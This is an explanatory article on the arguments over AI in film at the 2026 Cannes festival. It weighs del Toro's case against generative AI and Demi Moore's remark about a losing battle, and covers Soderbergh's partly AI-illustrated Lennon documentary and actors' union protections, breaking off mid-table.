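# The argument over AI at the 2026 Cannes Film Festival: del Toro, Demi Moore and Soderbergh

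## The festival, the film market and what was said about AI there

The Cannes Film Festival, held each May on the French Riviera, is probably the best-known film festival in the world. At its 79th edition, from 12 to 23 May 2026, people argued most about artificial intelligence (AI). The Mexican director Guillermo del Toro attacked the idea that an app can make art. The American actress Demi Moore, a member of the jury, called the fight against AI a losing battle. The American director Steven Soderbergh showed a documentary about John Lennon in which roughly a tenth of the footage was generated by software from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

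### The festival and its market

The festival's president, Iris Knobloch, and its director, Thierry Frémaux, speak for it. Frémaux, whose formal title is general delegate, chooses the films with the help of selection committees. Screen Daily (2026) reported that the festival received 2,541 features from 141 countries for the 2026 edition, about 1,000 more than a decade earlier. The films that Frémaux and his committees choose make up the Official Selection. Festival de Cannes' *The Festival’s Official Selection* (2026) lists six parts of it: the Competition, films Out of Competition, Un Certain Regard (a second contest with its own prize), Cannes Première, Special Screenings, and Cannes Classics (older films).

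Only a film in the Competition can win the Palme d'Or, the top prize. Frémaux announced 21 Competition films in April, and James Gray's crime drama *Paper Tiger* brought the total to 22 by the opening. According to Festival de Cannes (2026), the South Korean director Park Chan-wook led the jury of nine that chose the winner. The other jurors were three directors (Chloé Zhao, Laura Wandel and Diego Céspedes), four actors (Moore, Ruth Negga, Isaach De Bankolé and Stellan Skarsgård) and one screenwriter, Paul Laverty, a Scot who has worked with the director Ken Loach for thirty years and who had his own objection to AI.

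Moore and her fellow jurors judged only the films in Competition. Soderbergh's documentary had a Special Screening, which is part of the Official Selection but outside the Competition, and del Toro brought a restored version of a twenty-year-old film, so Moore did not judge either man's work. TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) reported that no AI was visible in the Competition, although a seller of AI tools told the site that many people were reluctant to admit using them.

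A trade market, the Marché du Film, runs alongside the festival, and producers go there to look for money and distributors to buy rights. *Cannes Marché Sets First Creator Economy Summit* (Szalai, 2026) gave its dates as 12 to 20 May. A film needs no invitation from Frémaux to be on sale there, so a film described as "at Cannes" may only be at the market. This was the case for *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, a $70 million thriller by Doug Liman, whose makers are said to have used AI for the lighting and backdrops. They were at the market looking for a distributor, according to Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026). The market also hosts conferences, including an AI for Talent Summit, then in its second year.

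The big Hollywood studios mostly stayed away from Cannes in 2026. None launched a blockbuster there or at the Berlin festival in February. RTÉ's *Cannes Film Festival opens, grappling with AI and Hollywood* (2026) reports that Frémaux attributed this to scheduling and turmoil in the industry. TheWrap's *Cannes Day 1* (2026) attributed it to money. Disney opened *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* at Cannes in 2023 to a lukewarm reception, and the film, which cost more than $400 million, took $384 million worldwide. Steven Spielberg and Christopher Nolan had new films only weeks from release in May 2026, but neither brought his to Cannes.

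Neither Frémaux nor TheWrap blamed AI for any of this. American independents were there, with Gray and Ira Sachs both in the Competition. But the gap left Soderbergh one of the few Hollywood directors of his standing on the programme, which probably drew more attention to his documentary.

### Why AI was already a sore subject

Hollywood had fought over AI three years earlier. The Writers Guild of America went on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, from 14 July to 9 November. It was the first time since 1960 that both had been on strike at once. Streaming pay was a major issue, and AI was a newer one. Writers feared that studios would have software draft scripts and hire people cheaply to revise them, and actors feared that a studio could scan them once and use the scan indefinitely. The writers won a rule that no studio could make them use AI or treat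 its output as a writer's work. The actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a computer copy of them. Studios could still use AI under these terms, and the unions had to return to the subject when the contracts ran out. Newsday (2026), carrying an Associated Press report from Cannes, noted that SAG-AFTRA had just reached a tentative new agreement with more detailed limits on AI.

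In February 2026 thousands of French actors and film-makers signed an open letter accusing AI tools of "plundering" their talent. RTÉ reported that job losses were mounting among dubbing artists and translators by the time the festival opened. That helps to explain why Frémaux included voice actors when he listed the people the festival stood with.

### Five terms

People at Cannes used "AI" for quite different things, and some of the disagreement was over which of them a speaker had in mind.

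Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce new images, video, sound or text from a prompt, usually a written instruction. Soderbergh used it in *John Lennon: The Last Interview* to illustrate parts of the conversation that were too abstract for photographs. In *Steven Soderbergh uses AI in docu about John Lennon at Cannes* (2026), an Associated Press interview, he recalled asking for circles of light that come out of nowhere and a black rose that ends up red.

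Assistive AI is the industry's name for tools that alter or organise material people have made. TheWrap gives dubbing, storyboards, accounting and scheduling as examples. One film example is *Watch the Skies*, a Swedish science-fiction film that reached American theatres in 2025 after the company Flawless had altered the actors' mouths on screen to fit English dialogue. It also shows why people dispute the line between assistive and generative AI, since software that gives an actor new lip movements is making pictures that no camera took. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the gentler-sounding "assistive". Flawless chose Cannes to launch what it calls its Assistive AI platform, TheWrap reported during the festival.

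Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter after filming, usually with computer graphics. For example, animators created Gollum, a creature in Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings*, based on the actor Andy Serkis's performance. Jackson was also at Cannes in 2026, and he put AI in the same category as visual effects.

A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real performer's face, body or voice. Val Kilmer died in 2025, and a film made with his family's consent uses AI to give him a part. A synthetic performer is a computer-made character that its makers present as an actor and that copies no single real person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, who first appeared in 2025 in a comedy sketch called *AI Commissioner*. Both cases caused an outcry in Hollywood. A performer or their family can refuse consent for a replica, but a synthetic performer isn't based on any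 one person who could be asked. Actors' complaints about synthetic performers are about lost work and whose performances the software learned from.

### The three speakers

Del Toro makes fantasy and horror films and is famous for the craftsmanship of his monsters. His film *The Shape of Water* won the Academy Award for Best Picture, and his most recent film was *Frankenstein*. He was at Cannes to present a restoration of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which first screened at the festival in 2006 and is about a girl in Franco's Spain who finds her way into a dark fairy world. He told the audience that nobody had wanted to finance it and that only one of his other films had been worse to make.

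Moore has been a star since the 1990s, when she appeared in *Ghost*, *A Few Good Men* and *G.I. Jane*. Her standing at Cannes comes from *The Substance*, which won the festival's screenplay prize in 2024 and brought her a Golden Globe and an Oscar nomination. She attended the 2026 festival to watch the Competition and vote, and had no film to promote.

Soderbergh won the Palme d'Or in 1989, aged 26, for *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*. Only Louis Malle had won it younger, according to Festival de Cannes' *From Sex, Lies, and Videotape to John Lennon*. He has since made the *Ocean's* films, a two-part life of Che Guevara and several features shot on iPhones, so trying new equipment was in character for him. His documentary draws on a radio interview that Lennon and Yoko Ono gave in their New York apartment on 8 December 1980, hours before a gunman killed Lennon. The sound recording was good, but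 nobody filmed the conversation.

### Chronology

- 9 April: Knobloch and Frémaux announced the programme in Paris. Knobloch used the occasion to say that AI would never know how to feel, a remark that Screen Daily (2026) took as the festival's position.
- 11 May: At a press briefing on the eve of the opening, Frémaux sided with artists against AI and called for legislation. The festival announced a sponsorship deal with Meta, to run for several years, on the same day.
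- 12 May: The festival and the market opened. Moore took a question about AI at the jury's press conference, and del Toro cursed AI while introducing *Pan's Labyrinth*.
- 13 May: Jackson, who received an honorary Palme d'Or, told a festival audience that AI was a new special effects tool. He added that nobody should reproduce an actor's likeness without consent, as Festival de Cannes' *Rendez-vous with (the brilliant) Peter Jackson* records.
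- 15 and 16 May: The market held its AI summit over two mornings. Marché du Film's *AI for Talent Summit* (2026) describes it as open by invitation only. Roxborough (2026) previewed a bill that included the director Darren Aronofsky and speakers from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.
- 16 May: *John Lennon: The Last Interview* had its premiere. This is the Associated Press's date, a Saturday; TheWrap's *‘John Lennon* (2026), a review, says Friday. The festival published its photocall for the film on the 16th, which fits the later date without proving it.
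- 19 and 20 May: The press began to deliver verdicts. Associated Press' *A filmmaking tool or an existential threat* (2026) came out on the 19th and found the tone "softening" in many quarters; The Gleaner (2026), a Jamaican newspaper, printed the same report the next day. TheWrap had reached a similar view by then, under a headline about curiosity winning over fear.
- 23 May: The jury gave the Palme d'Or to *Fjord*, by the Romanian director Cristian Mungiu. The runner-up prize, the Grand Prix, went to Andrey Zvyagintsev's *Minotaur*, TheWrap's *Cannes Film Festival 2026 Winners* (2026) reported.

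### What each speaker was talking about

The idea that Cannes had "split" over AI came from the press. Del Toro, Moore and Soderbergh did not debate each other. No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* presented two jurors' different answers at one press conference as a clash. Film Stories wrote of a festival turning into a referendum. The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* (2026) treated del Toro's curse, Jackson's talk and Soderbergh's premiere as episodes of one story, which gives the impression of a continuing exchange.

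On the day Moore spoke of a battle that could not be won, del Toro complained of people who say that it is useless to resist. He named nobody and was explaining why a film about a disobedient girl still mattered in 2026, so his remark may not have been a reply to hers, though it can look like one. AI was one part of his broader complaint about the times.

The three also spoke in different settings. A reporter from the trade paper *Variety* asked Moore how AI was affecting the business and whether anyone was doing enough to regulate it, so she talked about whether resistance can succeed and added that existing protection was probably too weak. Del Toro spoke to a cheering crowd about whether anyone should make art with AI at all. Soderbergh had a finished film to defend in his interview with the Associated Press, and he addressed the narrower question of when a particular use of AI is justified.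 He said it has to be necessary.

A director could agree with much of what del Toro, Moore and Soderbergh said. She might think that AI is here to stay, refuse to use it in her own films, and still accept that a colleague with a sound recording and no pictures had a fair reason to try it. The positions are hard to combine in a rule for everyone, because a festival that bars generative AI from its programme must also reject films whose directors found it necessary.

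## Guillermo del Toro's case for refusing AI

Del Toro won't use generative AI in his films, and at Cannes he told an audience not to believe people who say that resistance is useless. His reasons are scattered over three years of speeches and interviews. He gave the most detailed version in September 2026, four months after the festival.

### The screening on 12 May

*Pan's Labyrinth* opened the Cannes Classics programme. TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026) reported that the restorers worked from an original 35mm negative to produce a 4K version, which is about 4,000 pixels wide. Loreto's *Guillermo del Toro is bringing 'Pan's Labyrinth' to Cannes* (2026) reported that del Toro took part in every stage of the restoration. Ivana Baquero, who was 11 when she played the heroine, Ofelia, came to the screening with him.

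The audience at the 2006 premiere gave a 22-minute standing ovation, which is still the festival's record. The production had gone badly. In an interview just before the anniversary screening, *Guillermo del Toro returns to Cannes years after 22-minute ovation* (2026), he recalled that a major financier pulled out just after he had moved his family to Spain for the shoot. He said there were also forest fires, and that the crew had to irrigate the woods for months to make them look lush and planted every fern.

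Del Toro told the Cannes audience that the times had made *Pan's Labyrinth* "more pertinent than ever". He said people hear that "everything is useless to resist" and that "art can be done with a fucking app". Taking his answer from Ofelia, he said there is hope "if we can just leave a mark". He said the last choice people have is whether to give in to love or to fear, and that they should never give in to fear. He did not name AI in this passage, but TheWrap took the "app" to be partly a reference to it, which seems a safe reading given what he said later that day.

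### Which version of the speech holds

*当戛纳大骂AI之际，中国影视公司正在驯化这个洪水猛兽* (影视风向标, 2026), a June article in Chinese about Chinese studios' use of AI, gives a more dramatic account of the evening. It reports that del Toro said "Fuck AI" into the microphone after the film, that the room then applauded for 40 seconds, and that Frémaux declared it the first political statement of that year's festival.

According to Bream's first-hand report, *Original-Cin at Cannes* (2026), del Toro spoke before the film about leaving a mark and about love and fear. Afterwards he said that film and art had saved his life many times, then cursed AI, and the audience reacted at once. His line about the app probably belongs to the introduction, because in TheWrap's quotation it leads directly into the words about leaving a mark. However, TheWrap and Access Hollywood's *‘Pan’s Labyrinth’ Celebrates 20th Anniversary at Cannes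 Film Festival* both place those words after the screening.

The 40 seconds of applause and the remark by Frémaux have no such support. Bream describes sustained applause after the curse but doesn't time it. Frémaux had told reporters before the opening that politics at Cannes belongs on the screen, so the remark would have been out of character unless he was joking. The Chinese article also misdates del Toro's statement that he would rather die than use AI, placing it in interviews after the festival when he had said it the year before. The applause time and Frémaux's remark are best left out of accounts of the evening until a recording confirms them.

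On stage, del Toro complained about other people telling him that art can be done with an app. DW's *Cannes moments* introduced a smaller distortion by reporting that he said it can't, though he plainly believes that.

### His record before and after Cannes

Del Toro was calmer about AI in 2023, when he told people at the Annecy animation festival not to fear any intelligence but to fear stupidity, which he called natural. Mouriquand (2026), in *Guillermo del Toro*, quotes this alongside an angrier speech from the 2025 Lumière festival, where del Toro was presenting *Frankenstein*. He had already used the line about the app and cursed AI there, so the Cannes speech was largely a repeat. He also said that robbing people of art and emotion leads "towards the aesthetics of fascism". The remark about dying is also from 2025, and TheWrap reports it as a refusal to use generative AI in any of his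 work.

On 15 June 2026 del Toro spoke at a dinner in Hollywood in honour of his British Film Institute Fellowship. IANS's *Guillermo del Toro speaks up on AI and threats to creative freedom* (2026), drawing on *Variety*, reports that he called AI a form of "natural stupidity". In 2023 he had attributed the stupidity to humans and said AI was nothing to be afraid of. Now he warned that the world was on the verge of "image illiteracy". He said images exist to connect people and make them feel beauty, not just to be there. The News International's *Guillermo del Toro issues stark warning to Hollywood* (2026) reports that he also criticised corporate consolidation.

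In late July, del Toro went to Comic-Con in San Diego to announce that *Pan's Labyrinth* would return to cinemas on 9 October, in 3D for the first time. His instruction had been "Absolutely no goddamn AI". Mouriquand's article applies this to the whole restoration, but the words it quotes are about the 3D conversion, which involves deciding how near or far each object in a flat picture should appear. *Guillermo del Toro rules out AI for Pan's Labyrinth 3D re-release* adds that he chose the older methods although they cost more. He probably kept AI out of the 4K restoration too, since he supervised it, but the evidence is a journalist's paraphrase.

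The September explanation came in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Lang (2026), in *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose When Using AI*, reported for the animation site Cartoon Brew. Put together with the Cannes speech, it gives an argument with three premises:

1. Art needs a person's struggle and choices.
2. A prompt bypasses them.
3. Telling people that resistance is useless is itself a way to win.

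If all three are true, an artist should refuse AI and should distrust anyone who says that refusal is futile.

### Struggle or choices?

Del Toro tends to conflate struggle with choice. Losing a financier did not obviously make *Pan's Labyrinth* better. He says *Mimic*, an earlier film he made with the Weinsteins, was an even worse experience, and describes it as horrible rather than instructive. Some art takes hardly any labour. Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition in 1917, and his contribution was to choose it and present it as art.

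Choices are a better foundation for his case, and a good example is the Pale Man, the monster in *Pan's Labyrinth* with eyes in the palms of its hands. Del Toro told Reddit users that his team first sculpted the creature as an old man with a face. Within a week or a month, he happened to see a photograph of a manta ray and the poster for the horror film *Phantasm*, and he told the team to remove the face. Then he told them to put the eyes on the hands. He had spent a month or two with the creature by then, and he doesn't think he would have had the idea otherwise.

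He has also told the story differently. Festival de Cannes' *Guillermo del Toro opens Cannes Classics* quotes a 2017 talk in which he traced the Pale Man to a sculpture of St Lucy that he saw as a child in a church in Guadalajara. The saint had no eyes in her head and carried them on a plate. The long table of food in the same scene comes from Luis Buñuel's *Viridiana*, one of del Toro's favourite films. Both accounts rest on his memory more than ten years after the event, but they fit together well enough, since the manta ray may account for the missing face and St Lucy for the eyes. In both accounts, the design depended on what del Toro had seen and when, which is what he means by a person's choices.

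Just before the Cannes screening, del Toro also claimed that audiences "intrinsically know" when film-makers have made an effort and can sense that something was made by hand. This claim is much shakier, because he offers only his own conviction for something that could be tested by showing people shots without saying how they were made. If sellers of AI tools are right that many film-makers already use them without admitting it, audiences are failing to notice at least some of that use. His case for refusing AI doesn't depend on this claim, since the month he spent on the Pale Man could have been necessary to the design even if no viewer could tell.

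### What a prompt skips

Del Toro accepts that AI gets an artist "to the middle really fast". But he thinks that it removes the three-quarters of the process in which people come up with ideas they would not otherwise have had, and that the last tenth of quality comes from that back-and-forth.

This is a fair description of someone who types a sentence and keeps the first result. That person has decided very little, because the software determined the framing, the light and the faces. It is less accurate for someone who generates two hundred images, throws out most of them, notices something odd in one and starts again from there. Generated images can contain accidents too, and nothing in del Toro's account rules out that a strange one might have set him thinking just as the manta ray did.

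A defender of AI could also use del Toro's own story against him. Del Toro says "we" sculpted the creature, and the decisive steps in his telling are instructions he gave, to take out the face and put the eyes on the hands. The defender could reply that he was prompting his sculptors. Directors mostly work by telling other people what they want, and no one concludes that they bypass the creative process.

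Sculptors, though, make their own choices while carrying out a director's instruction. They decide how the skin hangs where the face used to be, and they can tell him that his idea is bad. If he gives the same instruction to an image generator, he still makes his choice, but the sculptors no longer make theirs. The argument from process is therefore a stronger case for the crew's role than for the director's, though people don't usually quote it that way.

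Del Toro's other objection is that AI makes "permutations of things that are already done", whereas creation makes something that has never existed. But the saint, the fish, the film poster and the scene from Buñuel that he combined all existed already. He anticipates this and calls his own combination alchemy, as opposed to terms in an equation, but the label doesn't explain the difference. The rest of his answer explains it better. He combined those images because they had stayed with him, one of them since childhood, and because he had time. Someone who gets dozens of finished pictures in a few seconds has little reason to spend a month on the problem. That is a real danger, but a stubborn artist could resist the temptation and still use the software.

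Del Toro argues that artists learn by doing the slow work, and that they never learn if software does it for them. At Comic-Con he said the issue was not who gets the job: "We are protecting a lineage of art." He argued that cutting one generation off from the craft cuts off the rest of the medium's history.

Jon Erwin's career partly supports this argument and partly supports the other side. Erwin is a former 3D animator who now makes biblical series with AI. He told TheWrap at Cannes that his latest, *The Old Stories: Moses*, took half the usual time and money, with the first episode finished in three months instead of the six he would have expected. He learned to animate before these tools existed, and his methods may leave fewer jobs where new animators can learn. Erwin thinks AI is the only way to bring film work back to Los Angeles. If he's right, beginners would have more productions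 to learn on. Neither he nor del Toro has figures for how many beginners these productions hire, and the dispute can't really be settled without them.

### Digital eyes and a single generated shot

The Pale Man's eyes in *Pan's Labyrinth* were computer-generated. Ivana Baquero, the film's star, told Access Hollywood that on set they were oval patches of green screen stuck to the palms of the actor Doug Jones. Effects artists replaced the patches later. Del Toro's *Pacific Rim*, about giant robots fighting sea monsters, relies on computer graphics far more heavily.

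That makes trouble for some of what he says. He told his interviewer at Cannes that "virtual filmmaking" interests him less because it doesn't court accidents, and he praises design that people make by hand, yet he has used digital effects for decades. It does less damage to his objection to AI. An artist put those eyes in the palms, in answer to a decision that del Toro had reached after weeks of thought. (Whether generative AI differs in kind from earlier effects is a larger question, and Peter Jackson took the other side of it at the same festival.)

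The 3D conversion shows where he draws the line. Converting a film to 3D is computer work, and he explained that "by hand" meant "A human made a decision of depth." By that standard he should object to any software that makes the decision itself, even if it generates no new scene and a technician checks the result. Many people in the industry would call such a tool assistive AI. His refusal in July was therefore broader than the one in 2025, which concerned generative AI. Its breadth isn't clear from the curse alone, and a man selling AI tools wore the same two words on a pin in Cannes.

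A film-maker who uses AI only once is a harder case for del Toro. Suppose a director spends three years writing, casting and shooting a film, runs out of money, and generates a five-second shot of a city at night. The argument from process applies to that shot, since a painter might have found something better while making it. But the rest of the film came from the director's own struggle and choices, and she also chose what the shot had to do and where it went. It would be strange to say that the shot stopped her film from being art.

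To condemn that one shot, del Toro has to rely on his argument about lineage. Someone would have learned from making it, and if every director makes the same reasonable exception, a lot of junior work disappears. The harm comes from everyone doing it, even if each of the films is excellent. That is a good reason for a union rule or a shared industry custom. It doesn't show that this director has failed as an artist, though del Toro's talk of dying first suggests he thinks she has.

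### Seth Rogen on writing

The Canadian actor and screenwriter Seth Rogen, a producer of *Tangles*, an animated film in the Special Screenings, made a related argument about scripts. According to TheWrap, he said that he doesn't understand what AI is supposed to do, and that Instagram videos announcing the end of Hollywood always show something dreadful. He said anyone whose instinct is to use AI "and not go through that process" shouldn't be a writer, because "you're not writing."

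Better software could make his complaint about the videos out of date, but not his point about writing, which doesn't depend on how good the result is. A person who asks for a screenplay and receives a brilliant one has still not written it. The Writers Guild secured much the same principle in 2023, when studios agreed not to treat AI output as a writer's work. Doing the writing also has a practical benefit, because writers often find out what a scene is about by drafting it badly, much as del Toro found the Pale Man by first giving him a face.

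The best reply is that a writer can use AI without skipping the process. Alan Pao, whose company sells AI tools to studios, was trying a screenwriting tool on his own new script and said it mostly gives feedback on what he has written. Pao has a product to promote, but the distinction is sound. A writer who drafts a scene, reads criticism of it and rewrites has gone through the process, whether the criticism came from a friend or software. Rogen joined the two conditions with an "and", so his sentence, taken literally, doesn't apply to this writer. It becomes relevant again if the feedback starts to include replacement dialogue and the writer accepts it, and there is no obvious point at which that person stops writing.

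Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, answered differently at the market's AI summit. "The reality is, storytelling is my art," he said, and he thought that telling stories might become easier. On that view, someone could stop being a writer and still be a storyteller, which is the title that matters. Aronofsky's studio, Primordial Soup, has applied this view in a series of wholly AI-made shorts about the American Revolution, which divided other film-makers. His answer works if he has the story in his head before he uses the software. Del Toro and Rogen both deny that the story exists that early, because they find a good part of it while doing the work that the software would save.

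### "Useless to resist"

The remaining premise is about power and has little to do with art. Del Toro is right that predicting AI's victory can help bring it about. If enough film-makers believe that AI has already won, they will stop refusing it and stop bargaining over it. Companies that sell AI gain from that belief whether or not it is true.

A belief can suit somebody and still be correct, and del Toro gave no evidence at Cannes that resistance would work. The comparison with fascism, which he made openly in 2025 and which is hard to avoid with a film about Franco's Spain, adds moral weight but doesn't explain how resistance would succeed. It also doesn't help his case that he called surrender a form of fear and then, a month later, appealed to fear himself by warning a Hollywood dinner that cinema illiteracy was close.

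The 2023 strikes support del Toro's case better than anything in his speech. Writers and actors resisted and won limits on AI, though not a ban, so resistance was not "useless" in setting the terms on which AI enters film-making. The strikes are much weaker evidence that resistance can keep AI out altogether, which was closer to what Moore had in mind when she spoke the same day of a battle "that we will lose".

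Del Toro may not need to win that argument, because *Pan's Labyrinth* gives a director who takes it seriously a reason to refuse AI even if Moore is right about how the fight will end. At the end of the film, Ofelia refuses to hand her baby brother to the faun who has been setting her tasks. Her stepfather, a captain in Franco's army, then takes the baby from her and shoots her. The narrator says that she left small traces of her time on earth for those who know where to look, and del Toro was asking his audience to leave the same kind of mark.

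## Demi Moore's case for working with AI, and the protection she found lacking

At the jury's press conference on 12 May, Demi Moore said that fighting AI was a losing battle, then questioned whether the film industry was protecting itself well enough. Many headlines left out her doubt about protection.

### The question and the answer

A *Variety* reporter asked Moore how AI was affecting the film business and whether there should be more regulation. In the magazine's article *Demi Moore Says Hollywood Must ‘Find Ways’ to Work With AI*, Shafer and Donnelly report that she called it a big question and said she always feels that "against-ness breeds against-ness". She said that AI is here, that fighting it is "a battle that we will lose", and that finding ways to work with it is "a more valuable path to take".

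She returned to the question of whether "we" were doing enough to protect ourselves, and said she didn't know but that her inclination "would be to say probably not". She then praised the "beautiful aspects" of using AI and said there was nothing to fear. In her view, true art comes from the soul, not from "the physical", and nothing technical can recreate it.

*Variety* asked Moore about regulation, which is up to governments, but she spoke of protecting "ourselves", which could also mean a union contract or a clause in one actor's deal. Her reply doesn't settle whether she wanted new laws. She may also have been a little less sure of defeat than the *Variety* text suggests. TheWrap's *Demi Moore Thinks Hollywood Must Find Ways to Work With AI* (2026) and Dawn's *Actor Demi Moore says fighting AI is a losing battle* (2026) both quote her as saying that fighting AI is "in a sense" fighting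 a losing battle, a qualifier that Shafer and Donnelly left out.

### How the answer changed in the retelling

Festival de Cannes published a milder version, in quotation marks, in which Moore says that fighting AI "totally" is "probably a lost cause". In the fuller reports she doesn't say "totally", and she uses "probably" only about the lack of protection, a remark the festival left out. Someone may have translated her words into French and back. *Nine takeaways from the 2026 Cannes Marché du Film* (Follows, 2026) has a similar line, "a battle we are likely to lose". The word "totally" makes the festival's version easier to defend than what Moore actually said, because people who can't win completely may still win something.

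*Variety* and TheWrap both put the lack of protection in their headlines. *Demi Moore says fight against AI is 'a battle'* (Leib, Cohall and Sanders, 2026) mentions it only near the end. Dawn's headline mentions only the losing battle, though its first sentence has Moore urging the industry to work with AI and protect itself from it. Far Out's *Cannes 2026* (2026) also has only the battle in its headline. The Lagos Review's headline, *Demi Moore warns Hollywood must embrace AI to avoid losing ‘battle’*, is the oddest, because it presents AI as a way to win a battle that Moore had advised Hollywood to give up. DW reported that she had declared the war against AI already lost, when she had only predicted that it would be.

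TheWrap made a different mistake by following "probably not" with Moore's remark about artists censoring themselves, as if it were part of her answer on AI. According to Shafer and Donnelly, she made that remark earlier, in reply to a question about political speech. Together, the quotations suggest that Moore regards limits on AI as a kind of censorship, but nothing else she said at the press conference supports that.

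### The backlash

Two days later, Giang-Paunon (2026) collected reactions for Fox News in *Demi Moore sparks ‘fascist propaganda’ backlash at Cannes*. The person who wrote "fascist propaganda" found it especially galling that Moore had spoken beside Park Chan-wook, whose film *No Other Choice* is about a man who loses his job and starts killing his rivals for a new one. Someone else wrote that she "sounds like an investor not an artist", and that the stars of the 1990s got rich and stopped caring whether the business could last.

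In the article, Moore's critics and defenders are all anonymous social media users. One defender wrote that the genie wasn't going back in the lamp. Paul Laverty, who answered after her at the press conference, talked about who owns the technology and did not attack her by name. There was some anger, but nobody has measured it, and it's hard to find a named actor or director who joined in.

Other stars had said much the same. Leib and colleagues quote Sandra Bullock, who told a business conference that the industry should make AI "our friend" while being "incredibly cautious", and Reese Witherspoon, who told her followers it was time to learn about AI. Steven Zeitchik, an editor at *The Hollywood Reporter*, told the same programme that actors who embrace the technology are "still the exception, not the rule".

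One of the anonymous critics made a good point. People who defend AI, this person wrote, never argue that it is good in itself, only that it is inevitable. That is a little unfair to Moore, who did mention beautiful aspects. But she didn't name any, and her advice rests on the inevitability argument, which in her version has three steps:

1. AI is here.
2. Because it is here, people who fight it will lose.
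3. So the industry should find ways to work with it.

### Is AI here?

Follows, who studies data on the film business, counted how often the trade papers' daily editions at Cannes mentioned each new technology from 2019 to 2026. He found that mentions of virtual reality and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) rose and then fell, while AI has been mentioned more often and over a longer period.

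Mentions only measure what people talk about, though. Follows himself notes that many start-ups at Cannes still run on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind NFTs, but their founders have learned not to use the word. People could just as easily be talking about AI more than they use it.

His notes from a week at the market are more useful here. People told him openly that they use AI to simulate focus groups, draw storyboards and suggest marketing copy, and more than a dozen pitched him start-ups for storyboards and other preparatory work. But AI as a creator remained "unsayable in polite company". So people at Cannes were certainly using AI for analysis, but hardly at all for acting. Actors have most reason to fight the uses that are still rare, and those are also the easiest to limit.

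### Will people who fight it lose?

A technology that is already widespread can still be stopped. Leaded petrol was on sale almost everywhere in 1970, and governments got rid of it. AI is harder to get rid of because so few people are needed to use it. Follows mentions Zack London, who makes short satirical AI films in Stockholm with a team of eight, under the name Gossip Goblin, and has had more than 500 million views. No agreement between American actors and studios can stop him. If "fighting AI" means driving it out of film-making altogether, Moore is very probably right that the fight can't be won.

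But most of the organised opposition was asking for better terms. eWeek's *AI Brings Val Kilmer Back for One Final Performance in New Drama* reports that members of the British actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in favour of refusing body scans on set until they had stronger protection. Moore's advice to stop fighting applies to very few people unless it covers this kind of bargaining, which sometimes succeeds, as it did for American writers and actors in 2023. Her argument sounds true because nobody can abolish AI, but it does harm if actors take it as a reason not to bargain.

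The claim that resistance is useless, which del Toro complained about, can become true if enough actors believe it. Adami's *IA : 4000 comédiennes et comédiens tirent la sonnette d'alarme* (2026), the French actors' open letter of February, describes a performer who was offered 250 euros to let AI use his image in an advert for a large French company, instead of two days' filming. If he thinks every other actor would sign, refusing costs him 250 euros and changes nothing, because the company will find another face. If he thinks the others would refuse too, he has a good reason to hold out, since the company must either pay more or book the two days. Whichever belief enough actors share will tend to come true, so a union helps by giving each actor grounds to expect that the rest will hold out.

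Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who negotiates for the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, applies the same reasoning to the companies. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* he told members that the studios are unsure about AI too, and that their uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". But actors' beliefs don't affect the software's quality or cost, and London will keep making his films regardless.

Moore's line about "against-ness" also claims that hostility produces hostility. The union's recent history partly supports this. Deadlock over AI helped cause the 2023 strike, while in 2026 the union and the studios settled without one. Afterwards the studios' spokesperson praised the union's "genuine commitment to partnership", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. But the studios remembered the damage from the 2023 strike, which was probably a major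 reason the 2026 talks were friendlier.

### Is working with it better?

Even people who are certain to lose a fight against AI have choices besides working with it. They can bargain for better terms, or they can try to delay the loss, since five more years of ordinary work are worth a lot to an actor of sixty. They can also refuse to use AI, as del Toro does.

Which of these options is best depends on the performer. Moore can turn down a scan and still find work. The French letter describes hundreds of less established performers who often can't afford to refuse a contract and sign away their rights to AI despite the risk to their image and future. For them, "working with it" may mean accepting the 250 euros. The critic who compared Moore to an investor was rude, but Moore does have less to lose than most of the people she was advising.

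### Nothing to fear, but not enough protection

Moore was probably talking about different things when she said there "really isn't anything to fear" and when she said protection was lacking, since the two remarks would otherwise conflict. Her reason for not being afraid is about where art comes from. She can believe that art is safe and still worry about the people who make a living from it.

Actors may not find this very comforting. The French letter complains that AI reduces a performer's work to "une voix, un visage" (a voice, a face). Those belong to what Moore calls the physical, and an advertiser offering to replace a two-day shoot wants them and has little use for the soul. Much paid acting is in adverts, dubbing and crowd scenes. Many actors live on that work between better parts, and they could lose it even if AI never makes a work of art.

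SAG-AFTRA has used an argument much like Moore's about the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* (2026) quotes the union as saying that Norwood has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion", and that audiences aren't interested in such things. The union still bargained for rules on synthetic performers, which it would hardly need if it were sure about audiences. Bargaining for them was sensible, because the claim about audiences is a forecast that may be wrong.

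### What the actors' union had just won

When Moore said that protection was probably inadequate, SAG-AFTRA's members were about to vote on a new contract. The union had announced a tentative deal on 2 May with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. Voting opened on 14 May, two days after the press conference, and ended in early June with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of only 19.25%. The contract runs for four years, a year longer than usual, from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

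The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which agents received the day before Moore spoke, gives the fullest account of the new contract's AI terms. Much of it concerns digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a guide to the previous contract, distinguishes between replicas that a producer makes in connection with an actor's job, often from a scan, and replicas that exist independently of the job. The new contract changes the rules for both.

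| Use | Under the 2023 contract | Under the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from the film's own footage, with no scan | Not spelled out | Same protection as a replica made from a scan |
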